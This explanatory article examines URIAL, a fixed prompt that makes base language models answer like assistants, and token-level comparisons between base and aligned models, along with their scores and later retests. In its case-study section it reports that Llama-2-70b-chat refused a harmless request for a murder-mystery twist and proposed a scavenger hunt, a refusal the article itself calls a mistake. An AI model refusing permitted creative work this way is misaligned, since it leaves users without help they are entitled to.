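# URIAL and token distribution shift: does alignment training change mostly style?

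## How base and aligned models were compared token by token (2023)

Developers usually train the language model behind a chatbot in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of documents. In alignment tuning, developers train it further on example answers and human judgements of answers, until it behaves like an assistant. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, asked what alignment tuning changes. They compared what models from before and after tuning would write next, one small piece of text at a time. Their predictions matched at most points, and the researchers judged the differences to be mostly stylistic. They then wrote URIAL, a fixed prompt meant to make a model without alignment tuning answer like an assistant. The conference version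 (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2024) appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

### Language models before and after alignment tuning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Meta's Llama-2 models, for example, split "Superman" into "Super" and "man". Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. A program chooses one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. Under greedy decoding, the program always chooses the most probable token. It can also draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question may get a different answer each time.

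A base model, which has only been pre-trained, continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both gave the right name, but nearly everything else in their responses differed. Llama 3.1 405B Base wrote "George W. Bush" and continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

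The further training has two main parts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model example instructions with good answers and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens of those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare whole answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert describes SFT as largely about format, and preference training as largely about style, with some gain in capability. He also lists a newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains on tasks whose answers a program can check. None of the models in the 2023 comparison had gone through RLVR. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model family, explains that Llama-2-chat,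 the most prominent model in the comparison, went through SFT and then RLHF.

A user can also steer a model without changing its weights by putting a few worked examples into the prompt. The model then tends to continue in the same manner. Researchers call this in-context learning, and URIAL relies on it.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis and LIMA

If a base model can already name the president in 2006, alignment tuning may change little beyond how it answers. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Pre-training text comes in many formats, from forum arguments to encyclopedia entries, and a helpful answer to a question is one of them. The researchers reasoned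 that if alignment only has to select that format, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

The researchers tested this by fine-tuning a LLaMa model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers, without any RLHF. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They chose varied prompts but kept the answers in the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 test prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model the researchers had trained from the same base on 52,000 examples.

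Two smaller experiments supported the same conclusion. Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as much data, but ChatGPT's helpfulness grades for its answers stayed flat. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no conversations, and when the researchers added 30, the share of excellent replies in test conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%.

These results measure the quality of finished answers. They fit the hypothesis, since training on a small set achieved a lot, but they do not show what the 1,000 examples changed inside the model or in its choice of words. The examples could also have taught something besides format. People preferred GPT-4 outright in the remaining 57% of cases, and Zhou and colleagues describe LIMA as less robust than commercial models. Lin and colleagues called the support from LIMA "indirect" because it came from finished answers,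 and wanted to see where in an answer, and on which words, alignment tuning makes a difference.

The hypothesis is also loosely worded. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" are not precisely defined, so supporters can cite quite different evidence for it: success with few examples, with few changed parameters, or with a prompt alone. The token comparison gives the hypothesis one specific meaning. If alignment tuning teaches format, a base model and its aligned version should agree on the tokens that carry information and differ on those that set tone and structure.

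### The procedure

Lin and colleagues had the aligned model answer a question *q* by greedy decoding, which produced the tokens *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on. For each position *t*, they then gave the base model the question and the answer up to *o*ₜ₋₁ to get its next-token distribution, P_base. The aligned model's distribution at the same position is P_align, and *o*ₜ is its most probable token because the decoding was greedy. The token distribution shift is the difference between P_base and P_align. The base model never adds tokens to the answer, so the next context contains *o*ₜ even when the base model ranks another token higher.

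Comparing two distributions over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens is unwieldy, so the researchers reduced each comparison to one number. They sorted the base model's tokens by probability and looked up the place of *o*ₜ in the list. This is the base rank, written η, and it sorts positions into three kinds:

- **Unshifted** (η = 1): the aligned model's token is also the base model's first choice.
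- **Marginal** (η = 2 or 3): the token is the base model's second or third choice, and random sampling could still plausibly produce it.
- **Shifted** (η above 3): the base model would be rather unlikely to produce the token.

One of the questions was who created the Superman cartoon character. Llama-2-7b-chat, the aligned 7-billion-parameter model, began with "Thank you for asking!", named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, and described them as "two American comic book artists and writers". After "two American comic book", it gave "artists" a probability of 48.35% and "writers" 45.42%, so greedy decoding chose "artists". Given the same question and the same half-sentence, the base model ranked "writers" first with 58.21%, followed by "cre", probably the start of "creators", with 16.42% and "artists" with 13.19%. The base rank of "artists" is therefore 3, which makes the position marginal. The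 disagreement is slight, since the aligned model gave the two words nearly equal probabilities and either word fits the facts.

### How often the models disagreed, and on which tokens

Lin and colleagues ran the procedure on 1,000 test instructions with three pairs of base and aligned models, all with about 7 billion parameters. Of the aligned models, Llama-2-chat had gone through SFT and RLHF, while Vicuna, which is also built on Llama-2, and Mistral-7b-instruct had gone through SFT only.

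| Base model | Aligned model | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-7b-chat | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama-2-7b | Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7b | Mistral-7b-instruct | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

For Llama-2-chat, the base model's first choice matched about seven tokens in nine, and 92.2% were among its top three. The rest, roughly one in thirteen, were shifted. Vicuna, which has the same base model, had a clearly lower share of shifted tokens. RLHF may explain the difference, but the two aligned models also differ in training data and prompts, and these figures are not enough to separate the causes.

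Other kinds of training can produce very different shares. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same three categories to models trained for reasoning and mathematics. After SFT, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% shifted, close to the 2023 figures. After reinforcement learning with the GRPO algorithm, 95.1% were unshifted and 0.2% shifted.

The researchers also listed the most common tokens at shifted positions. For Llama-2-chat, these include "Thank", "Hello", "Great", "Please", "However", "cannot" and "glad", along with fragments such as "apolog" (from "apologize") and "Rem" (from "Remember"). Vicuna's list includes "cannot", "Here", "There", "typically", "sorry" and "Additionally", and Mistral-instruct's includes "Sure", "harmful", "appropriate", "ethical", "Instead" and "However". Lin and colleagues group such tokens by their function in an answer. "Thank" and "Great" open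 it politely, "Here" and "including" introduce a list, "However" and "sorry" introduce a refusal or a warning, and "Remember" begins closing advice. They call these stylistic tokens because they give an answer its tone or structure but carry little information themselves.

Informative words tended to fall at unshifted positions, at least in the examples shown in the paper. When the question was about the smallest breed of dog, Llama-2-chat's answer gave the Chihuahua and its weight and length, and nearly all of those words were also the base model's first choice. The base model could also write a fluent answer by itself once it had the opening "Thank you for asking! The". This is the paper's most direct evidence that the model had the fact before alignment tuning, since nothing in the question or the opening reveals the answer.

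### The shift along the answer

Disagreement was greatest at the start of an answer and shrank from there. Lin and colleagues followed it with three measures, each averaged over the 1,000 examples at every position. Two are simple: the base rank, and the base probability, which is the probability that the base model gives to the aligned model's token. The third, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the whole distributions. For distributions P and Q over the same tokens *v* it is

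KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*v*) · log( P(*v*) / Q(*v*) ).

The sum is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as P puts more probability on tokens that are unlikely under Q. At the Superman position, the base rank is 3 and the base probability is 0.13. The divergence there is about 0.44, calculated from the published percentages using natural logarithms, with P_align as P and P_base as Q.

As an answer went on, the average KL divergence fell and the average base probability rose, coming close to 1 at late positions. The average base rank dropped below 5 soon after the fifth token. Ranks start at 0 in the graph but at 1 in the text, so this threshold could be off by one. The researchers conclude that alignment tuning matters most for the first few tokens. Once an answer has begun in the assistant's manner, the base model would continue it much as the aligned model does.

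That conclusion is plausible, but the curves probably overstate it somewhat. A longer context leaves fewer sensible continuations, so almost any two competent models will agree more towards the end of a text than at the beginning. Averaging by position is also a problem because answers differ in length, and only long ones contribute to the late positions. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025), which uses the same measure on mathematical reasoning, warns that absolute positions can mislead for this reason, so it expresses each position as a fraction of the answer's length, in 100 steps.

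### Limits of the design

At each token, the comparison gives the base model the aligned model's answer so far, so it cannot show what the base model would write on its own. Lin and colleagues observe that a base model left to itself may repeat the question, invent new ones or wander into related material. The 77.7% figure therefore does not mean that the base model would have written 77.7% of the answer unaided. The researchers include this condition in their summary, where they say that base models behave much like aligned ones when they have "an appropriate context as a prefix".

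Some of the agreement is also weak evidence about the effect of alignment. "Siegel" takes two tokens, "Sie" and "gel", and after "Jerry Sie" hardly any model of this kind would produce anything but "gel". Such positions still count toward the unshifted total. Positions where a fact first appears, as with "Chihuahua", are a better test of knowledge, but the published shares do not separate them from the rest.

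Lin and colleagues describe both models as reading the same context, but they note in an appendix that this description is simplified. Each aligned model received its official template, while the base model received a bare one with headings for the question and answer. In the Superman example, Llama-2-chat, unlike the base model, also received long instructions to be helpful, respectful and honest and to avoid harmful, unethical or biased content. Some of the shift towards "cannot", "responsible" and similar tokens may come from those instructions rather than from training.

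*Mistral 7B* (2023), the technical report on that model, recommends a system prompt containing the words "Always assist with care, respect, and truth". "Always", "assist", "care", "respect" and "truth" are all among the tokens that shifted most often for Mistral-instruct. If the model had this prompt during the comparison, as Llama-2-chat had its own, it may have been repeating words from its instructions. Giving the base and aligned models the same instructions would have settled the matter, but the URIAL paper reports no such run.

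The cutoff between marginal and shifted positions is a convention. *Think Outside the Policy* and *The Imitation Game* both kept it at rank 3, which makes their figures easier to compare with the originals but does not justify the choice. Rank is only a rough stand-in for probability. In the Superman answer, "authors" is the base model's fourth-ranked token, with a probability of 5.95%, so the position would have counted as shifted if Llama-2-chat had written it. But when a base model gives one token a probability of 99%, the second-ranked token counts as marginal even though its probability is 1% or less. A position can also count as unshifted when its probabilities have changed a lot. If alignment tuning raises the base model's top token from 30% to 99%, the category stays the same, although the difference would be noticeable in random sampling. A stricter measure could count every position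 where greedy decoding from the base model would have given a different token, which is 22.3% of positions for Llama-2-chat and a little under 18% for Vicuna and Mistral-instruct.

The weakest step is the inference from these numbers to "mostly stylistic". About 5–8% of positions shifted, counting every kind of token, but on the project's web page Lin and colleagues (2023) give that range as the share of stylistic tokens. The description of the shifted tokens as stylistic comes from reading lists of the most frequent ones. Such lists favour style, because a word like "However" can occur in hundreds of answers on any subject, while "Chihuahua" occurs in one or two. Content words could make up a good part of the shifted positions and still never reach the top of a list.

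Even the lists are not purely stylistic. Llama-2-chat's includes "Programming", Mistral-instruct's includes "prejud", presumably from "prejudice" or "prejudiced", and Vicuna's includes "information", "individuals" and "strateg". The first entry in all three is the end-of-text marker, which determines when the answer stops and isn't obviously either style or content. The base model's template may be part of the reason it ranks first, because it places the answer inside an open code block. At the end of an answer, a base model would naturally close the block, whereas the aligned model has learned to stop. Measuring how much of the shift is stylistic would require labelling the shifted positions one by one and counting them, which the paper does not do.

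## The URIAL prompt and its scores on just-eval-instruct

A base model that gets only a question, with no part of an aligned model's answer to continue, often fails to respond properly. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model produced repetitive, meaningless text when given only a question. Adding markers to show where the question ended and the answer should begin led to a sensible reply, and general instructions made the reply fuller. The 70-billion-parameter version also failed when it received instructions and plain labels but no examples. In 161 of 200 cases, it started again from the label "Query:" instead of answering.

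Lin and colleagues wrote the URIAL prompt to prevent such failures, and it goes in front of every question. URIAL stands for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment" (an LLM is a large language model).

### The instructions and the three examples

The prompt begins with a few lines of instructions that introduce what follows as a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, then describe how the assistant should behave. Lin and colleagues adapted the description from the system prompt for Llama-2-chat, keeping its rules on helpfulness, honesty and harmful content. They added that answers should be well structured, detailed and engaging in tone, and that the assistant may decline controversial topics. They left out Meta's advice to explain what is wrong with a question that makes no sense.

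Three questions with model answers come next:

- **A refusal.** The user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer expresses sympathy, declines in one sentence, and suggests talking to someone trusted or reporting a crime to the authorities.
- **A role-play.** The user is a detective who wants a suspect to confess without violating the suspect's rights. The answer lists six techniques, such as building rapport and staying silent, and warns against intimidation.
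- **A factual question.** The user asks for common types of renewable energy. The answer describes five, from solar to biomass.

All three answers open with a greeting and close in a friendly way. The two longer ones restate the question, give a numbered list in which each item has a short title and an explanation, and add a general remark at the end. Lin and colleagues chose lists because ChatGPT and similar models use them often. They also included stylistic tokens of the kind that had shifted in their comparison, such as "Hello", "However", "cannot" and "Remember".

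Each question appears under the heading "# Query:" and each answer under "# Answer:", both enclosed in the marks programmers use to set off code. The user's question follows the examples in the same layout, with its answer opened but left empty, so the most natural continuation is an answer in the style of the other three. The instructions and examples take up 1,011 tokens, or 671 words. Since they never change, a program can process them once, store the result and reuse it for every question.

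### Three simpler prompts

Lin and colleagues compared URIAL with three other ways of prompting a base model. One is a zero-shot prompt, which has only the headings and fences. Another adds three examples with plain answers like those common in older training sets. A plain answer to the energy question would just name the five sources.

The third method chooses new examples for every question. It searches about 800,000 instructions with answers and picks the three whose instructions are closest in meaning to the question. These examples are more relevant than URIAL's fixed ones, but the method is slower because the model has to process a different prompt each time.

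URIAL has restyled answers, general instructions and an example refusal, all of which the prompt with plain examples lacks. A higher score could come from any of the three, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style.

### The test set and its judges

To score the answers, the researchers assembled just-eval-instruct, a set of 1,000 instructions from existing collections. It has 800 ordinary requests, with 420 from AlpacaEval, 300 from the LIMA test prompts and 80 from MT-Bench. The other 200 are harmful requests, with 100 from a collection of attempts to provoke bad answers and 100 from MaliciousInstruct. GPT-4 labeled 37.7% of the instructions as seeking information, 24.9% as involving reasoning and 40.2% as being about everyday life. An instruction can have more than one label.

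GPT-4 scored the answers to the ordinary requests one at a time, from 1 to 5, on five aspects: helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. It gave a short reason for each score. ChatGPT scored the safety of the answers to the harmful requests, also from 1 to 5. Neither judge had reference answers, so the factuality scores depend on GPT-4's own knowledge. The average weights all six aspects equally, including safety.

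In checks on samples, people approved 94.1% of GPT-4's explanations for its scores, and human choices between pairs of answers agreed with the GPT-based judgements 87.8% of the time. The approval rate is the weaker check, since a reader can find an explanation reasonable even if they would have given a different score on their own.

Nobody can now repeat the scoring exactly through OpenAI's public API, because OpenAI has shut down both models used by *just eval*, the Allen Institute for AI's scoring tool. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists shutdown dates of September 2024 for gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 and March 2026 for gpt-4-0314.

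### The scores

The table gives the average score, the scores for four of the six aspects, and the mean answer length. Both versions of Llama-2-70b ran in compressed 4-bit form.

| Model and method | Average | Helpfulness | Depth | Engagement | Safety | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, zero-shot | 2.90 | 3.05 | 2.69 | 3.09 | 1.57 | 162 |
| Llama-2-7b, plain examples | 3.18 | 3.32 | 2.67 | 3.23 | 1.97 | 87 |
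| Llama-2-7b, retrieved examples | 3.72 | 3.98 | 3.62 | 4.02 | 2.17 | 157 |
| Llama-2-7b, URIAL | 4.33 | 4.22 | 3.88 | 4.65 | 4.29 | 200 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 4.47 | 4.10 | 3.91 | 4.70 | 5.00 | 247 |
| Mistral-7b, URIAL | 4.63 | 4.57 | 4.18 | 4.74 | 4.92 | 186 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 4.44 | 4.36 | 3.89 | 4.47 | 4.75 | 155 |
| Llama-2-70b, URIAL | 4.74 | 4.72 | 4.30 | 4.85 | 4.96 | 171 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 4.67 | 4.50 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.00 | 258 |

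URIAL clearly beat the other prompts on Llama-2-7b and came close to the chat version of that model. On Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b, it scored higher than the aligned versions. Its best score was 4.74, just below GPT-3.5-turbo (4.75) and the later of two GPT-4 versions (4.80). Lin and colleagues conclude that when a base model is well pre-trained, SFT and RLHF may matter less than people had believed, at least for the kinds of request they tested.

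The average score is 0.61 higher with URIAL than with retrieved examples, and more than half of that increase comes from safety, which rises from 2.17 to 4.29. This is unsurprising, since URIAL's instructions forbid harmful content and one of its examples is a refusal. The other five aspects also improve, engagement the most. Safety also explains nearly all of the remaining gap between URIAL and Llama-2-7b-chat. On the other five aspects, URIAL averages 4.34 and the chat model 4.36.

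### More, fewer and different examples

Lin and colleagues also tried a version with eight examples and 2,026 tokens, adding one each on mathematics, coding, poetry, a procedure and safety. For Llama-2-7b, the average rose slightly, from 4.33 to 4.37. The six scores behind those averages tell a different story:

| Examples | Helpfulness | Clarity | Factuality | Depth | Engagement | Safety | Sum | Average |
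|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 4.22 | 4.81 | 4.16 | 3.88 | 4.65 | 4.29 | 26.01 | 4.33 |
| Eight | 4.08 | 4.79 | 4.09 | 3.68 | 4.61 | 4.97 | 26.22 | 4.37 |

Safety gained 0.68 points, while the other five aspects lost a total of 0.47. The net gain of 0.21 across six aspects raised the average slightly. The eight-example prompt was therefore slightly worse for ordinary requests, and the researchers recommend three examples. On Mistral-7b, the averages were almost the same, at 4.63 with three examples and 4.62 with eight.

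A single example can be enough for a large model to score well. With only the renewable-energy example and 543 tokens, Llama-2-70b scored 4.62 overall and 4.88 for safety, up from a zero-shot safety score of 1.50. The instructions must have produced most of that safety gain, since the example doesn't show a refusal.

The researchers then replaced all three examples on Mistral-7b, and the score changed from 4.63 to 4.64. They take this as a sign that the choice of examples matters little. Testing one alternative set on one model is weak evidence, and later results partly contradict their interpretation.

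Huang and colleagues tested the parts of the prompt more systematically. They used a later version of URIAL, in which a question about deep-frying a turkey replaces the detective example, and had GPT-4o score the responses to 100 ordinary and 100 harmful requests. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, headings alone averaged 2.60, and headings with instructions averaged 3.25. The three examples with only simple labels averaged 4.28, higher than the complete prompt's 4.19. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the complete prompt did best, with 4.83 against 4.73 for the examples alone. At all three model sizes they tested, every prompt with examples scored higher than every prompt without them.

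The researchers also had GPT-4 write new answers to the same three questions. The new refusal was sympathetic and full of advice, but it never said outright that the assistant would not help. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the safety score fell from 4.97 to 3.50, then rose to 3.88 when the researchers inserted URIAL's own sentence, "However, I cannot assist with that request". The same sentence reversed nearly half of the drop on the 13-billion-parameter model, and the largest model's score had hardly dropped at all. Small models seem to copy the wording of an example quite closely, so a prompt that works well on one of them may depend on a few phrases.

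### Comparisons by people

For a check that did not depend on GPT models, Lin and colleagues drew 100 instructions at random and showed people pairs of answers.

| Base model | URIAL better | Aligned version better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 20.0% | 8.9% | 71.1% |
| Llama-2-70b | 16.5% | 8.4% | 75.1% |

URIAL won about two thirds of the comparisons that had a winner, but most had none, and with only 100 instructions that leaves few decided cases. The result supports a claim that URIAL is about as good much more strongly than a claim that it is better. That may be enough for the paper's main argument, because a base model with a short prompt was expected to be far worse than one trained with SFT or RLHF.

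In the project's code repository, AI2 breaks down a similar comparison on AlpacaEval by aspect. Against Mistral-7b-instruct, URIAL won on depth in 42.6% of cases and lost in 37.8%. On factuality, it won 12.3% and lost 14.7%, and the rest were ties. For Llama-2-70b, wins and losses on factuality were equal at 9.4%. URIAL's answers were thus fuller and more engaging than those of the aligned models, but no more accurate. This fits the idea that both versions of a model draw on the same knowledge from pre-training.

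### How far the scores can be trusted

The judging criteria closely resemble the prompt. GPT-4 rated how well structured, detailed and engaging each answer was, and URIAL's prompt contains instructions to write that way and examples that do. Meta's system prompt for Llama-2-chat mentions none of these qualities. On Mistral-7b, detail and engagement account for almost half of URIAL's lead over the aligned version. A fairer test of training against prompting would also have given the aligned models the same examples, but the URIAL paper reports no scores for that.

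The wording of URIAL's instructions probably matters less than its examples. When Huang and colleagues replaced the instructions with Meta's system prompt and kept everything else the same, the average score changed by only 0.02 on both the smallest and the largest model.

Length is a less likely explanation. People often suspect GPT judges of favouring long answers, but URIAL's answers on Llama-2-70b scored higher than the chat model's despite being a third shorter. URIAL's answers were longer on Mistral-7b, however.

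System prompts could have put some aligned models at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues used the recommended system prompts, which they acknowledge may make a model more cautious. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Llama-2-7b-chat averaged 4.34 with its system prompt and about 4.6 without it. The 70-billion-parameter chat model scored almost the same with or without the prompt, and URIAL still scored higher. At the two smaller sizes, the chat models scored higher than every variant of the complete URIAL prompt.

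The scores also cluster near the top of the scale. Clarity is above 4.8 for URIAL and every aligned model, and safety is close to 5 for most of them. A test like this can show that a zero-shot base model is much worse than an assistant, but it is poor at separating good assistants. A lead of 0.07, as on Llama-2-70b, means little without an estimate of the random error.

The claim that URIAL overtakes alignment tuning when the base model is strong is based on two wins and one narrow loss, with only three base models, two of them from the same family. In the first version of the paper, Lin and colleagues report that the open models, with or without URIAL, were weak at coding, mathematics and scientific topics, while OpenAI's models did about equally well in almost every subject. These weaknesses have a limited effect on the average scores because the set contains so many everyday questions.

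### The case studies

Lin and colleagues also give three examples of what a prompt might preserve but training might damage. The first is a question about whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name. Mistral-7b-instruct answered that it had not, while the base model with URIAL correctly answered that the company became Meta Platforms in October 2021. The researchers suggest that SFT can make a model forget what it learned in pre-training.

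One wrong answer can't establish that, since the aligned model may still have the fact but fail to produce it in this context. Huang and colleagues tested more broadly, with 3,610 factual questions from Natural Questions. Llama-2-7b answered 30.7% correctly as a base model and 27.5% with URIAL, while the chat version answered 18.6% correctly. The test counts an answer as correct only if the right words appear in the first sentence, so the chat model's lower score doesn't necessarily mean it forgot facts. When the researchers gave the chat model its system prompt, its score dropped to 10.2%. Both runs used the same weights, so lost knowledge can't explain that drop. Some of the original gap may also come from how the chat model begins its answers.

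In the second case, Llama-2-70b-chat was asked for a creative twist in a murder mystery. It declined because such stories might cause harm or discomfort, and proposed a scavenger hunt instead. The base model with URIAL offered ten twists. The refusal is plainly a mistake. URIAL's larger lead in helpfulness on this model (4.72 against 4.50) is consistent with more such mistakes, but the researchers did not count them.

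Five of the ten twists are the same sentence with one noun changed: the killer turns out to be someone previously considered a victim, a witness, a suspect, a red herring or a minor character. The user had asked for something other than old tropes. GPT-4, the judge, still praised "10 unique ideas" and gave the answer 5 out of 5 on all five aspects.

In the third case, Llama-2-7b with URIAL answered four questions in a conversation about a Bloody Mary. The program added each finished exchange to the prompt as another example. The model kept track of the drink and suggested names for it, but it also recommended beef broth as a type of tomato juice.

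Lin and colleagues recommend URIAL mainly as a baseline and a research tool. A developer can use the same prompt to compare base models from different laboratories, or to follow one model's progress during pre-training, without fine-tuning each version. Lin and colleagues also write that URIAL should not replace SFT or RLHF in all scenarios, and that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

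## Retests of URIAL on more models and longer conversations (2024 to 2026)

The scores on just-eval-instruct come from three base models answering single questions. For longer conversations, Lin and colleagues offered only the Bloody Mary exchange, from which they inferred that an assistant's ability to converse "might be largely from the base models themselves". In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL compared nine base models with their aligned versions in two-turn conversations. URIAL kept up with alignment tuning on two of the nine, and only on the first question.

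### Scores on MT-Bench

The test was MT-Bench, which has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics, coding and the humanities. The model answers each question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. Just-eval-instruct also includes MT-Bench questions, but scores only one answer to each.

| Base model | URIAL, turn 1 | URIAL, turn 2 | Aligned version, turn 1 | Aligned version, turn 2 |
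|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 3.91 | 7.14 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 5.55 | 8.06 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 4.65 | 8.29 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 7.14 | 8.78 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

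On the first turn, URIAL was slightly ahead for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, the two base models on which it had also won in the original paper, but not for the other seven. On the second turn, it was behind for all nine models, by between 0.42 points (Llama-2-70B) and 3.99 points (GPT-4-Base).

The gap between URIAL and the aligned models also grew between model generations. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the aligned version's average score over both turns rose from 7.20 to 8.74, while URIAL's fell from 7.11 to 6.40. The two versions of Mistral-7B show the same pattern. Some of URIAL's early success probably came from the modest quality of the aligned models available in 2023.

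This is clearest in coding and mathematics. In coding, Llama-2-70B with URIAL scored 4.15, a little above the chat model's 3.75, but Llama-3-70B with URIAL scored 4.35 against 7.85 for its aligned version. In mathematics, the aligned Llama-3-70B scored 7.35, compared with 3.80 for the base model with URIAL. Lin and colleagues had warned that these subjects might still need tuning.

The strangest result came from GPT-4-Base, which averaged 6.50 with URIAL, lower than Llama-2-70B. On the humanities questions it scored 5.93, while even Llama-2-7B scored 8.08. The prompt must have suited this model badly, since a lack of knowledge can hardly explain these scores.

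The weak results are unlikely to come from a careless reproduction of URIAL, because Zhao and colleagues ran the prompt themselves only on Mixtral and GPT-4-Base and took the other seven URIAL scores from the project's own repository. In that repository, AI2 lists MT-Bench results for 11 base models with URIAL, and all of them scored at least one point lower on the second turn than on the first. GPT-3.5-turbo scored about a quarter of a point lower on the second turn, and GPT-4's score did not drop.

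Huang and colleagues also ran MT-Bench and got lower scores throughout. In their test, Llama-2-70B-chat beat URIAL on both turns, scoring 6.65 to 6.34 on the first and 5.98 to 4.34 on the second. So even URIAL's first-turn win on this model depends on the details of the run.

The same researchers also tested URIAL on two other kinds of task. IF-Eval has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length. Llama-2-7B met 26.5% of these requirements on average as a base model, 20.6% with URIAL and 41.5% as a chat model. URIAL may have lowered the score because its examples push every answer towards the same layout, whatever the user asked for. On T-Eval, which tests the use of software tools, base models with URIAL beat the chat models at the two larger sizes, by 45.5 to 39.8 and 46.9 to 41.3, though on only 100 samples.

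### Decoding settings

Part of URIAL's performance comes from settings outside the prompt. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at zero it always picks the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, which helps keep a base model from repeating itself. MT-Bench normally varies the temperature by category and applies no repetition penalty, but URIAL's MT-Bench script sets the temperature to zero and the penalty to 1.15.

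Zhao and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-v0.2, run with URIAL's settings, scored 6.61 on the first turn without examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Its score without examples depended heavily on the temperature, while the aligned version did about equally well under every setting they tried. They conclude that fine-tuning changes the next-token distribution so that even fairly random sampling produces good text. Base rank mostly doesn't capture this kind of change, because a model can keep the same top-ranked token while becoming much less likely to pick a bad one.

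An appendix to the URIAL paper by Lin and colleagues reports greedy decoding for all models and a repetition penalty of 1.1 for base models, although Zhao and colleagues write that the paper did not explicitly discuss these settings. The figure of 1.15 comes from the MT-Bench script, while AI2's example command for AlpacaEval uses 1.1. The project probably used different values for different tests.

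The examples help even when the decoding settings are good. In the original paper, the zero-shot baseline used the same decoding settings as URIAL and scored far lower. Zhao and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4-Turbo and the win rate is adjusted for length. Mistral-7B-v0.2 won 2.9% of these comparisons without examples and about 8% with URIAL, so the near-tie on MT-Bench understates how much the prompt helps.

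### What the examples and instructions contribute

Zhao and colleagues print a later version of the URIAL prompt that contains no refusal. It keeps the renewable-energy question and adds an arithmetic problem and the question about deep-frying a turkey. They tested every subset of the three examples on Mistral-7B-v0.2, with and without the written instructions. Each added example tended to raise the first-turn score and lower the second-turn score. The instructions made little difference to either score.

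Examples also mattered most in the tests by Huang and colleagues, where even the smallest Llama-2 model with examples scored higher than the largest without them. But the instructions made answers from the two smaller of their three models safer and slightly less helpful. On the smallest, adding the instructions to the headings and examples raised safety from 4.75 to 4.97 and lowered helpfulness from 4.29 to 4.05. MT-Bench has no category for harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues would not have seen the gain in safety.

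To find out what a model takes from the examples, Zhao and colleagues removed or rearranged their parts. The table gives first-turn scores.

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| The same answers, each under the wrong question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Answers to other questions in the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
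| Answers to questions in other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 |

The answers alone worked almost as well as complete pairs, which suggests that the model mainly needs examples of good answers. But pairing the same three answers with the wrong questions hurt performance. The swap left the answers' tone and layout unchanged, so the models evidently also picked up how an answer relates to its question, and imitated the mismatch. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with classification tasks, where earlier research had found that wrong labels in the examples do little damage.

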